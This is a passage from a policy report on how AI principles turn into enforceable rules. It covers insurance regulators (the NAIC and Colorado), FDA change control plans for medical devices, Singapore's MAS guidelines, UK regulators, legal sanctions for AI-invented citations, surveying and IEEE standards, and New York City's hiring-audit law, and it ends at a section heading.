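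The programme is meant to reduce the risk of "adverse consumer outcomes", which the bulletin defines as decisions that harm a consumer in a way that breaks rules the regulator already enforces. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* points out that the NAIC deliberately left bias and harm undefined. This narrows the 2020 principle on fairness. If a model charges one racial group more because of its members' shopping habits, and state law lets insurers use those habits, the outcome is not adverse under the bulletin's definition. The bulletin also reduces consumers' recourse, because it creates no new right to a review.

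The bulletin can lead to penalties indirectly. Commissioners can already open a *market conduct examination*, an inspection of how an insurer treats its customers. The bulletin lists the records an examiner may request, including the written programme, test results and supplier contracts. If those records show unlawful pricing, the commissioner can act under the state's existing laws on unfair trade practices, which allow fines and, in serious cases, loss of the licence. Lacking a written programme does not in itself break the law, but it will make it harder for an insurer to show that its models are lawful.

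Many states adopted the model bulletin quickly. Alaska issued its version on 1 February 2024, less than two months after the NAIC's vote, according to the NAIC's adoption list (2026). Mondaq's *The implications and scope of the NAIC model bulletin* reports that by April 2025, 24 states had adopted it and four more had issued related rules or guidance of their own. The same article found no sign yet of significant enforcement, so the adoption count shows only how many commissioners had announced an expectation.

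Since then the NAIC has worked on the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of forms that an examiner can send to an insurer to check its answers. The forms cover how much AI the insurer uses and for what, how it governs that use, how its high-risk models work, and what data go into them. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reports that 12 states began a pilot in March 2026, that company surveys would run until 30 September, and that a revised tool would go out for comment in September. The pilot states have used the forms in both conduct and financial examinations, according to an NAIC working group summary (2026).

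No state has to use the tool. When an industry representative asked whether the pilot would be mandatory, Commissioner Humphreys replied that the association had no power to bind the states, according to minutes from the NAIC (2025). But the form can still put real pressure on insurers, because the regulator that sends it also controls their licences. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, advises insurers to treat a request from their home regulator as an early examination, because their answers may influence how closely the regulator inspects them later.

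The tool shows an examiner whether an insurer tests for bias and what those tests found. It does not set a level at which a difference between groups becomes unacceptable. A model law could set one, but according to the same minutes, insurers were united in opposing a model law and favoured further guidance.

### Colorado's attempt to set a number

Colorado started with a statute, SB 21-169, which its legislature passed in 2021. It bans insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates based on race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. Outside data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits or social media activity, is information beyond the traditional factors for the type of insurance.

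The statute defines unfair discrimination by results, so nobody has to prove that the insurer meant to discriminate. Broadly, a model discriminates unfairly if it uses data correlated with a protected characteristic and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and if the difference is larger than the real link to insurance costs can justify. This definition keeps far more of the fairness principle than the NAIC's bulletin does. It also establishes, in general terms, when a difference between groups is acceptable, which most lists of principles leave out. But the statute doesn't put a number on "reasonable correlation" to costs, and the legislature left that to the state's Division of Insurance.

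The Colorado Division of Insurance's governance regulation took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and its *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the rules to car and health insurers. The regulation requires insurers to have policies and controls to find out whether outside data and models cause unfair discrimination "with respect to race", and to correct any discrimination that the Division's tests detect. It therefore addresses only race, although the statute still bans unfair discrimination on every characteristic it lists. One practical reason to start with race is that insurers usually know an applicant's sex but have no record of sexual orientation or religion and no established way to estimate them.

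Most life insurers do not record race either. The Division's solution appears in a draft testing regulation from September 2023, which Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023) describes. Insurers would estimate each applicant's race with a method called BIFSG, developed by the RAND Corporation, which combines first name, surname and address. They would then run two comparisons between white applicants and each of the other groups:

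- *Approval.* Does the insurer approve the groups at different rates, after allowing for factors such as age and the type of policy?
- *Price.* Do the groups pay different premiums for each $1,000 of cover?

Under the draft, a difference would trigger further testing only if it was statistically significant and at least five percentage points in approval rates or 5% in price. The insurer would then have to test which outside data contributed to the difference, but the difference would not by itself prove a violation.

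Suppose a life insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 83% of Black applicants. Under the draft, an insurer with 1,000 applicants in each group would have to investigate this seven-point gap. The American four-fifths rule would not flag it, because the Black approval rate is 92% of the white rate, well above the rule's 80% threshold. With only 100 applicants in each group, a gap this large could arise by chance about 15% of the time even if the insurer treated both groups alike, so it would not count as significant and the insurer would not have to investigate. The draft would have been stricter than the four-fifths rule for large insurers and fairly lenient towards small ones.

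The American Academy of Actuaries raised the same statistical problem in comments on Colorado's draft test for car insurance. The draft relied on p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce a result. A trivial difference can have a tiny p-value in a very large sample, and a serious difference may not be statistically significant in a small one. Flagging only gaps above a minimum size, as in the life insurance draft, solves the first problem but not the second. The Division had not yet chosen a threshold for car insurance, and the actuaries offered to help it find one but did not recommend a figure. Estimating race from names also introduces errors, because many Black and white Americans share surnames, and these errors tend to make real gaps look smaller.

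Colorado's numbers are still in draft. Life insurers were due to describe their tests in an annual report in December 2024, but the Division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* waived that part of the report because the Division had adopted no testing rules. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a later version of the bulletin extends the waiver to car and health insurers, and the waiver lasts for each type of insurance until the Division adopts a test for that type. Insurers must still have the governance framework and report on the rest of it.

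In practice, Colorado's rules currently look much more like the NAIC's than the statute would suggest, because both rely on governance documents. But Colorado's statute already bans discriminatory results, so the commissioner could bring a case on the statute alone. Without an agreed test, though, the two sides would argue about how to measure those results.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

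American law already requires manufacturers to get authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling most medical devices of moderate or high risk. Authorisation covers a particular device for a particular *intended use*, such as finding suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults. Machine learning fits this system badly because a manufacturer can improve a model by retraining it on new data, after which it may no longer behave like the one the FDA reviewed.

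In October 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. They did not take these from the OECD, although several cover the same ground in more concrete terms:

| General aim | Device principle |
|---|---|
| Fairness | The people in clinical studies and data sets should represent the patients who will use the device |
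| Reliability | Manufacturers should keep training data separate from test data and test under clinically relevant conditions |
| Human oversight | Manufacturers should assess how well the person and the model perform together |
| Transparency | Users should get clear, essential information |
| Accountability over time | Manufacturers should monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining |

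Knowing the setting in which software will be used makes it possible to test whether the human oversight principle works in practice. For example, a radiologist can have the authority to override the software and still accept nearly every wrong suggestion. Measuring how the radiologist and the software perform together would reveal this.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published its own version in January 2025. This version also has ten principles, but puts more emphasis on understanding the device's intended use from the start. Neither version is binding, and neither gives figures for how representative the data or how accurate the device must be.

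The FDA obtains those figures through the *predetermined change control plan*. Congress created the legal basis for it in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later and reissued it in August 2025. A manufacturer that wants to update its model later can include a plan in its original application. The plan has three parts:

1. *A description of the changes.* The manufacturer lists each change it intends to make, such as retraining on images from more hospitals or accepting images from a new type of scanner. It states what performance it expects afterwards, whether updates will happen automatically, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way. A general intention to improve the model is not enough.
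2. *A protocol for making them.* For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The tests need acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will tell users about an update and watch for problems afterwards.
3. *An impact assessment.* The manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

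The FDA reviews the plan with the device and can ask for changes before agreeing to it. After that, the manufacturer can make the listed updates without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and keeps records.

In an invented example, a plan for the lung software might allow retraining every six months. Each new version must find at least 90% of collapsed lungs in a set of X-rays it has never seen, and at least 88% among men and among women. If the next version finds 93% overall but only 86% among women, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, even though it is better on average. A principle about representative data can thus become a condition that stops a product update.

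Updates under the plan must also normally stay within the intended use, so a company could not extend the software from collapsed lungs to tumours without applying again. It would usually have to apply again to rewrite the plan itself, too. Many companies bring devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to earlier ones. To prevent gradual drift, Congress requires these companies to compare their product with the earlier device as it was before any changes under a plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan when it should have applied for a new authorisation is selling a device unlawfully, and the FDA can go to court to stop it.

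The FDA's guidance is formally non-binding, like the NAIC's bulletin, but each individual plan binds the manufacturer because the FDA authorises it as part of the device. A vague recommendation can therefore lead to an exact duty for one product. The weakness is that the manufacturer proposes the criteria and has an interest in targets it can easily meet. The public depends on FDA reviewers to notice targets that are too easy, because the agency publishes only summaries of authorised devices. This is still deferral, but the FDA checks the manufacturer's choice, and can refuse it, before the product reaches patients.

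A change control plan gives patients no new way to challenge a result. The device principles create duties to inform users, who are mostly clinicians. This gap matters less than in lending or housing, because a patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask a doctor for another opinion, and the doctor has professional duties that the software company lacks.

### Singapore: from voluntary principles to supervisory expectations

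The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and the supervisor of its banks, insurers and other financial firms, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) in November 2018, six months before the OECD adopted its own. The announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018), presents the FEAT principles as guidance for strengthening firms' internal governance. OpenGov Asia reported that MAS did not intend them to be prescriptive.

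ITU's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* reprints all 14 principles. Those on customers' rights are unusually clear. Customers should have channels to "enquire about, submit appeals for and request reviews of" decisions made with AI, and the firm should take into account any relevant, verified information they supply. On request, they should get a clear explanation of which data the firm used and how the data affected the decision. The OECD principles don't mention appeals or reviews.

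The fairness principles are looser. A firm should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups "unless these decisions can be justified", and should justify any use of personal attributes. The text does not specify who decides whether a justification is good enough, so a bank that charges younger borrowers more could cite higher default rates and approve that justification itself.

MAS then worked with the industry on methods for applying the principles, through a consortium called Veritas. In 2022 the consortium's 27 members released five white papers, a checklist and free software (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority of Singapore-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies*, 2022). Under the fairness method, a bank assessing a lending model, for example, would describe what the model is for and whom it could harm, look for bias in the data, measure how differently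 the model treats each group, justify its use of personal attributes, and plan how to monitor the model once it is in use.

The method helps a bank define its own fairness objective. This again leaves the choice to the bank, with the advantage that the bank has to write down what it chose and what the figures were. Gradient Institute, which helped develop the method, calls the properties in the principles "aspirational" in *Monetary Authority of Singapore*. Two lawyers, Jamieson and Lai, noted in *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* that the method created no mandatory duties and that nobody had yet tried it beyond simulated studies. In June 2022 MAS published a review of how well certain firms' policies met the fairness objectives and how they worked in practice, according to DataGuidance's *Singapore*.

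The Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management increased the pressure on firms. MAS proposed them on 13 November 2025, consulted until 31 January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. Firms should meet the sections on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027. They should meet those on controls over a system's life cycle and on staff and technical capability from 7 October 2028.

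Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarises the four main expectations. Firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage them throughout a system's life, control risks from other companies' AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) adds that boards and senior managers have to set the firm's risk appetite. The expectation about outside suppliers is perhaps the most useful to customers, because a bank remains accountable for AI that another company built or runs and so cannot answer a complaint by blaming its supplier.

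MAS guidelines are not law, and a firm commits no offence by departing from them. But MAS can consider a firm's compliance when assessing its risk, and can then supervise the firm more closely or use its powers over the firm's licence. The guidelines are therefore somewhat stronger than the 2018 principles, although both depend on the same supervisor.

None of the four expectations concerns appeals. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, MAS meant the draft guidelines to complement the 2018 principles, so the customer's right to a review remains in the older, weaker text. The move towards enforcement has favoured the parts of the principles that protect the firm from its own AI. A supervisor responsible for keeping banks sound can be expected to favour those parts, which fits the prediction that an intermediary keeps what matches its own task.

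Firms have also had much say in what compliance will mean. ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms in Asia, strongly supported the aim of the guidelines in its response to the consultation. Tan reports that respondents generally supported an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. In March 2026, before the guidelines were final, MindForge, a consortium of 24 firms and others, published a handbook for putting them into practice (described in Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*). Edelman's theory suggests that supervisors will treat following the handbook's procedures as proof of good conduct. It is too early to tell whether they will, because the first expectations do not apply until October 2027.

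### Britain: five principles and no new duty

The British government took a more hands-off approach. Its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government asked existing regulators to apply these principles within their own sectors. It did not place them under a legal duty to do so, but said it might later.

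In early 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. Most replies explained how existing powers covered the principles. The Financial Conduct Authority matched each one to rules it already enforced, such as the duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers and the regime that makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm. The data protection regulator did the same with data protection law. The medicines regulator, which had helped write the 2021 device principles, described planned changes to its device rules.

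These replies added few new requirements, but existing rules can still give effect to the principles. For contestability, the Financial Conduct Authority pointed to its rules on complaints and to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A borrower who thinks a bank's software treated them unfairly can complain to the bank and then, free of charge, to an ombudsman who can order compensation. This remedy is stronger than any in the texts written for AI in Singapore or by the NAIC, and it long predates the principle, but it depends on the borrower suspecting that something went wrong. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised financial regulators for waiting to see what happened, and asked the Financial Conduct Authority for practical guidance on AI and consumer protection by the end of the year.

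### Why more survived in some cases

| Case | What a regulator can enforce | Who chooses the measure of fairness | Route for the person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| States using the NAIC bulletin | Existing insurance law | The insurer | Existing complaint to the state |
| Colorado | A ban on unfair results and a governance framework | The regulator, once it adopts a test | Existing complaint to the state |
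| FDA-regulated devices | The authorised plan for each device | The manufacturer, with the FDA's agreement | None in the plan |
| Singapore finance | Existing powers over firms; the new guidelines count in supervision from 2027 | The firm | Appeals under the voluntary 2018 principles |
| British finance | Existing conduct rules | Mostly the firm | Complaint to the firm, then the ombudsman |

Insurers, banks and most makers of risky devices all need a regulator's permission to operate or sell, so each regulator could put pressure on firms without waiting for a new AI law. This shared requirement cannot explain the differences between the cases.

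Whether a regulator oversees a defined product explains more. The FDA knows what a device is for, so it can ask for a meaningful figure. The NAIC's bulletin covers uses from advertising to fraud detection, and no single measure would suit them all. Colorado partly supports this explanation. Its most exact draft concerned a narrow decision, whether to approve a life insurance application and at what price, but that draft has not become a rule. A well-defined decision makes it possible to set a number, but the number may still be politically or technically unacceptable.

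The type of harm probably explains part of the difficulty. When software misses a collapsed lung, doctors can usually establish that the software was wrong. When an insurer charges two groups different prices, the parties can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the gap is unfair. Colorado's legislature tried to settle this by accepting gaps that match real differences in cost, but someone still has to decide which costs count and how close the match must be.

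The timing of the regulator's decision may matter most. A device manufacturer that proposes vague criteria risks losing money through a delay in getting its product or plan authorised. Insurers and banks can usually keep using a model while regulators work out what to ask for, so they have little reason to press for a number. This would explain why Colorado's test could stay in draft for years while individual device plans had to contain exact criteria from the start. It also suggests that changing who loses money from delay would do more to produce exact criteria than rewriting the principle would.

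A handful of cases cannot separate these explanations. Device regulation combines a narrow product, a measurable harm and approval before sale, so any of the three could be responsible. The cases are also among the best documented, and regulators that adopted principles and then did nothing leave far fewer records. Official documents show what a regulator can demand but seldom how often it does so. Colorado and the states that use the NAIC's bulletin offer the fairest comparison because they supervise the same industry under otherwise similar laws. If Colorado adopts its test, researchers could compare how the same insurer's model treats applicants there and in a state that asks only for a written programme.

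## Professional rules and disciplinary records

Professions put pressure on individuals, whereas the regulators of insurers, devices and banks put it on companies. A professional who fails to catch a software error can lose their livelihood. Law offers the most evidence, because judges publish their decisions about lawyers who relied on invented cases.

### How a profession binds its members

People in licensed occupations usually have to follow a code of conduct to keep their licence. The code is usually short and general, so a committee publishes opinions on how it applies to new situations. When a client, judge or colleague complains about a member, investigators look into it, and a tribunal or court can reprimand, suspend or strike off the member.

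In the United States, the highest court of each state generally controls lawyers' licences and adopts the rules of conduct. Most of those rules follow a model written by the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association that does not license lawyers. The ABA's ethics committee interprets the model rules in formal opinions. These are advisory, so ignoring one is not in itself an offence, but a disciplinary panel may use it to decide what the underlying rule required.

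A judge can also penalise a lawyer directly for misconduct in a case. This penalty is called a court sanction, and it puts the lawyer's licence at risk only if a disciplinary authority takes up the matter. Most of the AI cases in the news are court sanctions.

### What Opinion 512 requires

The ABA issued Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI, in July 2024. The opinion explains what lawyers' existing duties mean when they use a tool such as ChatGPT, and it creates no new rules.

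| Existing duty | What it means for generative AI | Closest OECD principle |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Understand the tool's abilities and limits, and check its output as far as the tool and task require | Systems that work properly and safely |
| Confidentiality | Get the client's informed consent before entering case information into a tool that learns from what users type | Privacy |
| Communication | Tell clients about AI use if they ask, or if its output will influence a significant decision | Transparency |
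| Candour to the court | Check citations and arguments before filing, and correct mistakes afterwards | Systems that work properly and safely |
| Supervision | Set a clear policy on AI and train staff | Accountability |
| Reasonable fees | Bill only for time actually worked | None |

The section on fees shows how exact this method can be on an issue that matters to clients but that no list of AI principles covers. Lawyers may not charge unreasonable fees, which include fees for hours they did not work. If a contract used to take five hours and now takes 15 minutes of prompting and 45 minutes of review, the lawyer can bill only one hour.

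The opinion is much vaguer about checking. The right amount depends on the tool and the task, so the opinion defers to the lawyer's judgment. But the lawyer remains responsible for the result, which a judge may see within weeks.

Opinion 512 omits several AI principles. It imposes no duty on lawyers to consider the environment or society, and it entitles only the client to an explanation. The committee warned that biased training data can lead to discriminatory results, but mainly as a reason to distrust a tool's output. It did not ask lawyers to check whether their use of AI treats people unfairly.

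California's 2023 guidance for lawyers does include the rule against discrimination, and it warns them about bias when they use AI to screen potential clients or employees. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* lists California among the states whose bar regulators had issued their own opinions or guidance.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known sanction for invented citations came in June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata had sued the airline over a knee injury, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers asked ChatGPT for cases that supported his side, and a colleague signed the brief without reading any of them. Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, so the court ordered copies. The two lawyers then submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel described the legal analysis in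 one excerpt as "gibberish".

Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He imposed the sanction under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Because Castel had raised the issue without a request from Avianca, a sanction required bad faith, which is more than carelessness. He found bad faith in the colleague's failure to check anything and in the first lawyer's silence after failing to find one of the cases.

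Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. The legal news site Above the Law pointed out that he did not refer them for professional discipline.

### Typical penalties

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, analysed the database's American entries in October 2026. Of the 587 entries involving a lawyer, 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. These sums include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. Only 116 entries, or 20%, recorded a professional sanction, and some of the others were only warnings.

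Lawyers who hide fake citations tend to receive harsher penalties. A Colorado lawyer noticed fake citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said an early admission might have led to a lighter penalty.

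A penalty of a few thousand dollars may not deter everyone. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court not to cite nonexistent cases again, then cited more in the next sentence. But such stories cannot show how many lawyers started checking their citations after reading about *Mata*.

Professional discipline is even rarer in the British records. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents, one of them from the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal. This is partly because only 18% involve lawyers or their firms, while 64% involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. Self-represented people are also the largest group in the American data, with 885 entries. Better professional discipline would therefore not address most of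 the problem.

### Has the number of cases fallen?

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The totals for the first three quarters of 2026 were 462, 435 and 376, with 117 so far in the fourth.

Some of this apparently steady fall probably reflects delays in adding cases. Going by the quarterly figures, about 1,406 decisions date from before April 2026. The database contained 1,455 on 17 May, which would leave only 49 for the first seven weeks of a quarter that now has 435. Charlotin must have added many of that quarter's cases later, so the autumn total will probably rise and the summer total may too. The fall also starts from a very high level, as 2026 already has more cases than all previous years combined.

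Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. This is plausible, because lawyers seem to be using AI more while recorded cases fall, which would mean fewer recorded cases per use. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one fake at the GPT-4o rate and 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate. But GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so the experiment cannot show whether newer models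 explain the fall in 2026.

### What a count of sanctions measures

A fake citation enters the database only if an opponent, clerk or judge notices it, the judge discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. The total therefore depends on how often fake citations are detected as well as how often lawyers file them. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs with fake citations in one year and courts catch 4% of them. The next year lawyers file 5,000 and courts catch 8%. Both years produce 400 cases, although the number of briefs with fake citations fell by half.

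If better models replace invented cases with subtle misreadings, the number of sanctions could also fall while judges still receive filings that misquote or misstate the law. A false quotation from a real case is harder to catch than an invented case, because someone has to read the case rather than just search for it. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law.

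As courts adopt automated checking tools, however, the number of recorded cases could rise even if lawyers become more careful. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested caught 84% of the errors they had planted in legal texts. Judging by its overall score, roughly six in ten of its alarms were false, so a person still has to check each one.

The database also covers some countries better than others. About two-thirds of its entries are American, and Robert notes that American court information is easier to obtain. A country may have few entries because its lawyers are careful or because its court records cannot be searched.

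Rule-makers have concentrated on citations, the part of the problem that is easiest to check. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the State Bar of California has proposed a rule that would explicitly require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a similar change to another state's court rules. Such rules narrow the general duty of competence but leave careless lawyers fewer excuses.

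### Surveyors: a detailed standard

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) wrote new rules for AI. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out its professional standard, which uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. The standard took effect for all members and regulated firms on 9 March (RICS, 2026). RICS uses "must" for mandatory requirements and "should" for best practice, and nearly all the duties in this standard are mandatory.

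Suppose a bank asks a surveyor to value a flat, and the surveyor's firm uses software that suggests a price. The software can influence the valuation, so it probably has what the standard calls a "material impact" on the service. Several mandatory duties then apply:

- Before using the software, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the best tool for the job, taking into account the risks of error and bias.
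- Before buying it, the firm must ask the supplier in writing about its training data, environmental impact and liability.
- The firm must list the software's risks in a register and review the register at least every quarter.
- It must tell the bank in advance, in writing, when and why it will use AI. Its terms of engagement must explain how the bank can contest that use or seek redress.
- A named, qualified surveyor must accept responsibility for a written decision on whether the output is reliable. For large numbers of automated valuations, the firm can check random samples instead.

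RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary cases and expects courts to do the same. The law firm CMS's *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026) also notes the consequences for professional indemnity insurers. A surveying firm's terms must state how far its insurance covers AI, if that information is available, so a client could learn of an exclusion before anything goes wrong.

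The RICS standard makes accountability more concrete than ISO/IEC 42001 does by requiring a named surveyor to be responsible. On bias, however, it mostly requires records. A firm must describe the risk, plan how to manage it and state how much risk it will accept, but the standard sets no limit on bias. It is also too recent to have a disciplinary record like the legal profession's.

RICS has less control over surveyors than a bar has over lawyers, because people in Britain can work as surveyors without joining. Mortgage lenders usually insist on RICS members for valuations, however, so how much the threat of expulsion matters depends partly on what clients demand.

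### Computing: broad codes without a licence

The codes of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the engineering association IEEE come much closer to the AI principles. The ACM's 2018 code treats everyone as a stakeholder in computing. Under the code, members should avoid harm and discrimination and make the public good their central concern. They should also take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. IEEE members promise to put public safety, health and welfare first.

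Neither association controls a licence, so the most it can do is expel a member, and many programmers never join. American engineering boards offered a licensing exam in software engineering from 2013 but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people took it. An experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill found no effect of the ACM code on developers' decisions, though the codes can still influence members who believe in them.

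### IEEE as a standards body

IEEE also writes technical standards, so it could in principle require its members to follow a detailed AI standard, as RICS did. It has written suitable documents but has not made compliance with them a condition of membership.

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes how to turn ethical values into design requirements. ISO and the IEC adopted it the following year. For the company that sells a city its software for ranking social housing applicants, the process would look roughly like this:

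1. The company describes how the city will use the software and whom it will affect, including people who never touch it.
2. It asks those people, or their representatives, about possible benefits and harms. The questions come from three ethical traditions, which concern consequences, character and duty.
3. It ranks the values that emerge and turns the important ones into requirements. Fair treatment might lead to a requirement that applicants can correct wrong information, and then to a function that recalculates a ranking within two days of a correction.
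4. It looks for ways the design could fail to meet these requirements and changes it to reduce the risk.
5. It keeps records that link each function to the value behind it.

An outsider with access to these records could see where a value disappeared. This makes IEEE 7000 better than most standards at preserving the reasons for a requirement. But the company still decides which values matter most, and the process sets no minimum level of fairness.

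Most published evidence of the method's use comes from people who helped develop it. For example, Bednar and Spiekermann (2022), in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, tried the three kinds of questions on several products and found that they brought out a wide range of values. Spiekermann helped lead the work on the standard. The study supports the second step, but it does not show that companies build different products as a result.

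IEEE 7010 (2020) is a recommended practice for measuring how an AI system affects people's wellbeing. It covers 12 areas, including health, work, community and the environment. A team consults users and other affected people, chooses indicators, collects data before and after release, and uses the results to improve the system. A housing team might measure applicants' stress as well as the time officials save. The standard keeps much of the OECD's first principle, that AI should benefit people and the planet, which most binding texts omit. But a recommended practice consists mainly of "should" statements, and published accounts of organisations completing the whole assessment are hard to find.

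### Clients, courts and everyone else

Professional rules protect some people besides clients. In *Mata*, Castel listed harms to the opponent, who wasted money exposing the fake cases, and to the judges whose names appeared on them. But these people were all connected to a court case. Suppose a landlord's law firm uses an AI tool to decide which tenants to pursue for unpaid rent, and the tool picks out those with foreign names. Under Opinion 512, the firm must understand the tool, protect the landlord's information and bill the landlord fairly. The tenants would have to rely on discrimination law, and few would know the firm had used AI.

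Lawyers have good reason to put clients first. A lawyer who had to weigh everyone's interests equally would be a poor advocate, and the other side can hire its own lawyer. Clients are also well placed to enforce a lawyer's duties, because they usually know who the lawyer is, receive the work and can complain. This argument is weaker when the other side is a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer, and it does not apply to a surveyor, who is supposed to give an independent opinion.

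The RICS standard goes somewhat further than Opinion 512. A firm must get written consent from the people affected before uploading their private data, and must consider any available information about a tool's effects on others. In the valuation example, however, the client is the bank, so the firm must notify the bank and explain to it how to seek redress. The firm owes neither duty to the buyer, who could lose a mortgage because the software undervalued the flat.

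Among these professions, those with the broadest duties to the public have the weakest penalties. ACM members owe duties to everyone but risk little more than their membership. Lawyers can lose their careers, but they owe their duties mostly to clients and courts. Such narrow duties are less of a problem in medicine, where the patient is usually both the client and the person harmed by a wrong answer.

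## Field audits: what organisations do once a rule applies

Disciplinary records cover only people who were caught. In a field audit, researchers instead choose organisations that a rule may cover and check what each has done. This is the most direct way to find decoupling, where an organisation's documents comply with a rule but its practice stays the same. But so far, most field audits of AI rules have struggled to establish even whether the documents exist.

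### How New York City measures bias

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 covers tools that score, rank or screen applicants and employees seeking promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

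The law reduces fairness to a comparison of how often a tool selects people from different groups. Under DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must at least calculate the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 20 / 30 = 0.67, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

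Local Law 144 does not require the employer to act on the 0.67. The employer can publish it and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city narrowed the principle of fairness to one ratio for two characteristics, leaving out age and disability, and then required employers to publish that ratio rather than treat applicants fairly.

The ratio can also hide bias, because several employers may pool their data for one audit even if they hire for different jobs. In this invented example, a tool disadvantages women who apply to be engineers and men who apply to be nurses:

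| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Nurse | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

An auditor who checked each job separately would find two ratios below 0.8, while one who pooled the jobs would find perfect equality. This problem also arises in practice. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

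Much else depends on the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. DCWP does not approve auditors, but they must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

### What students found at 391 employers

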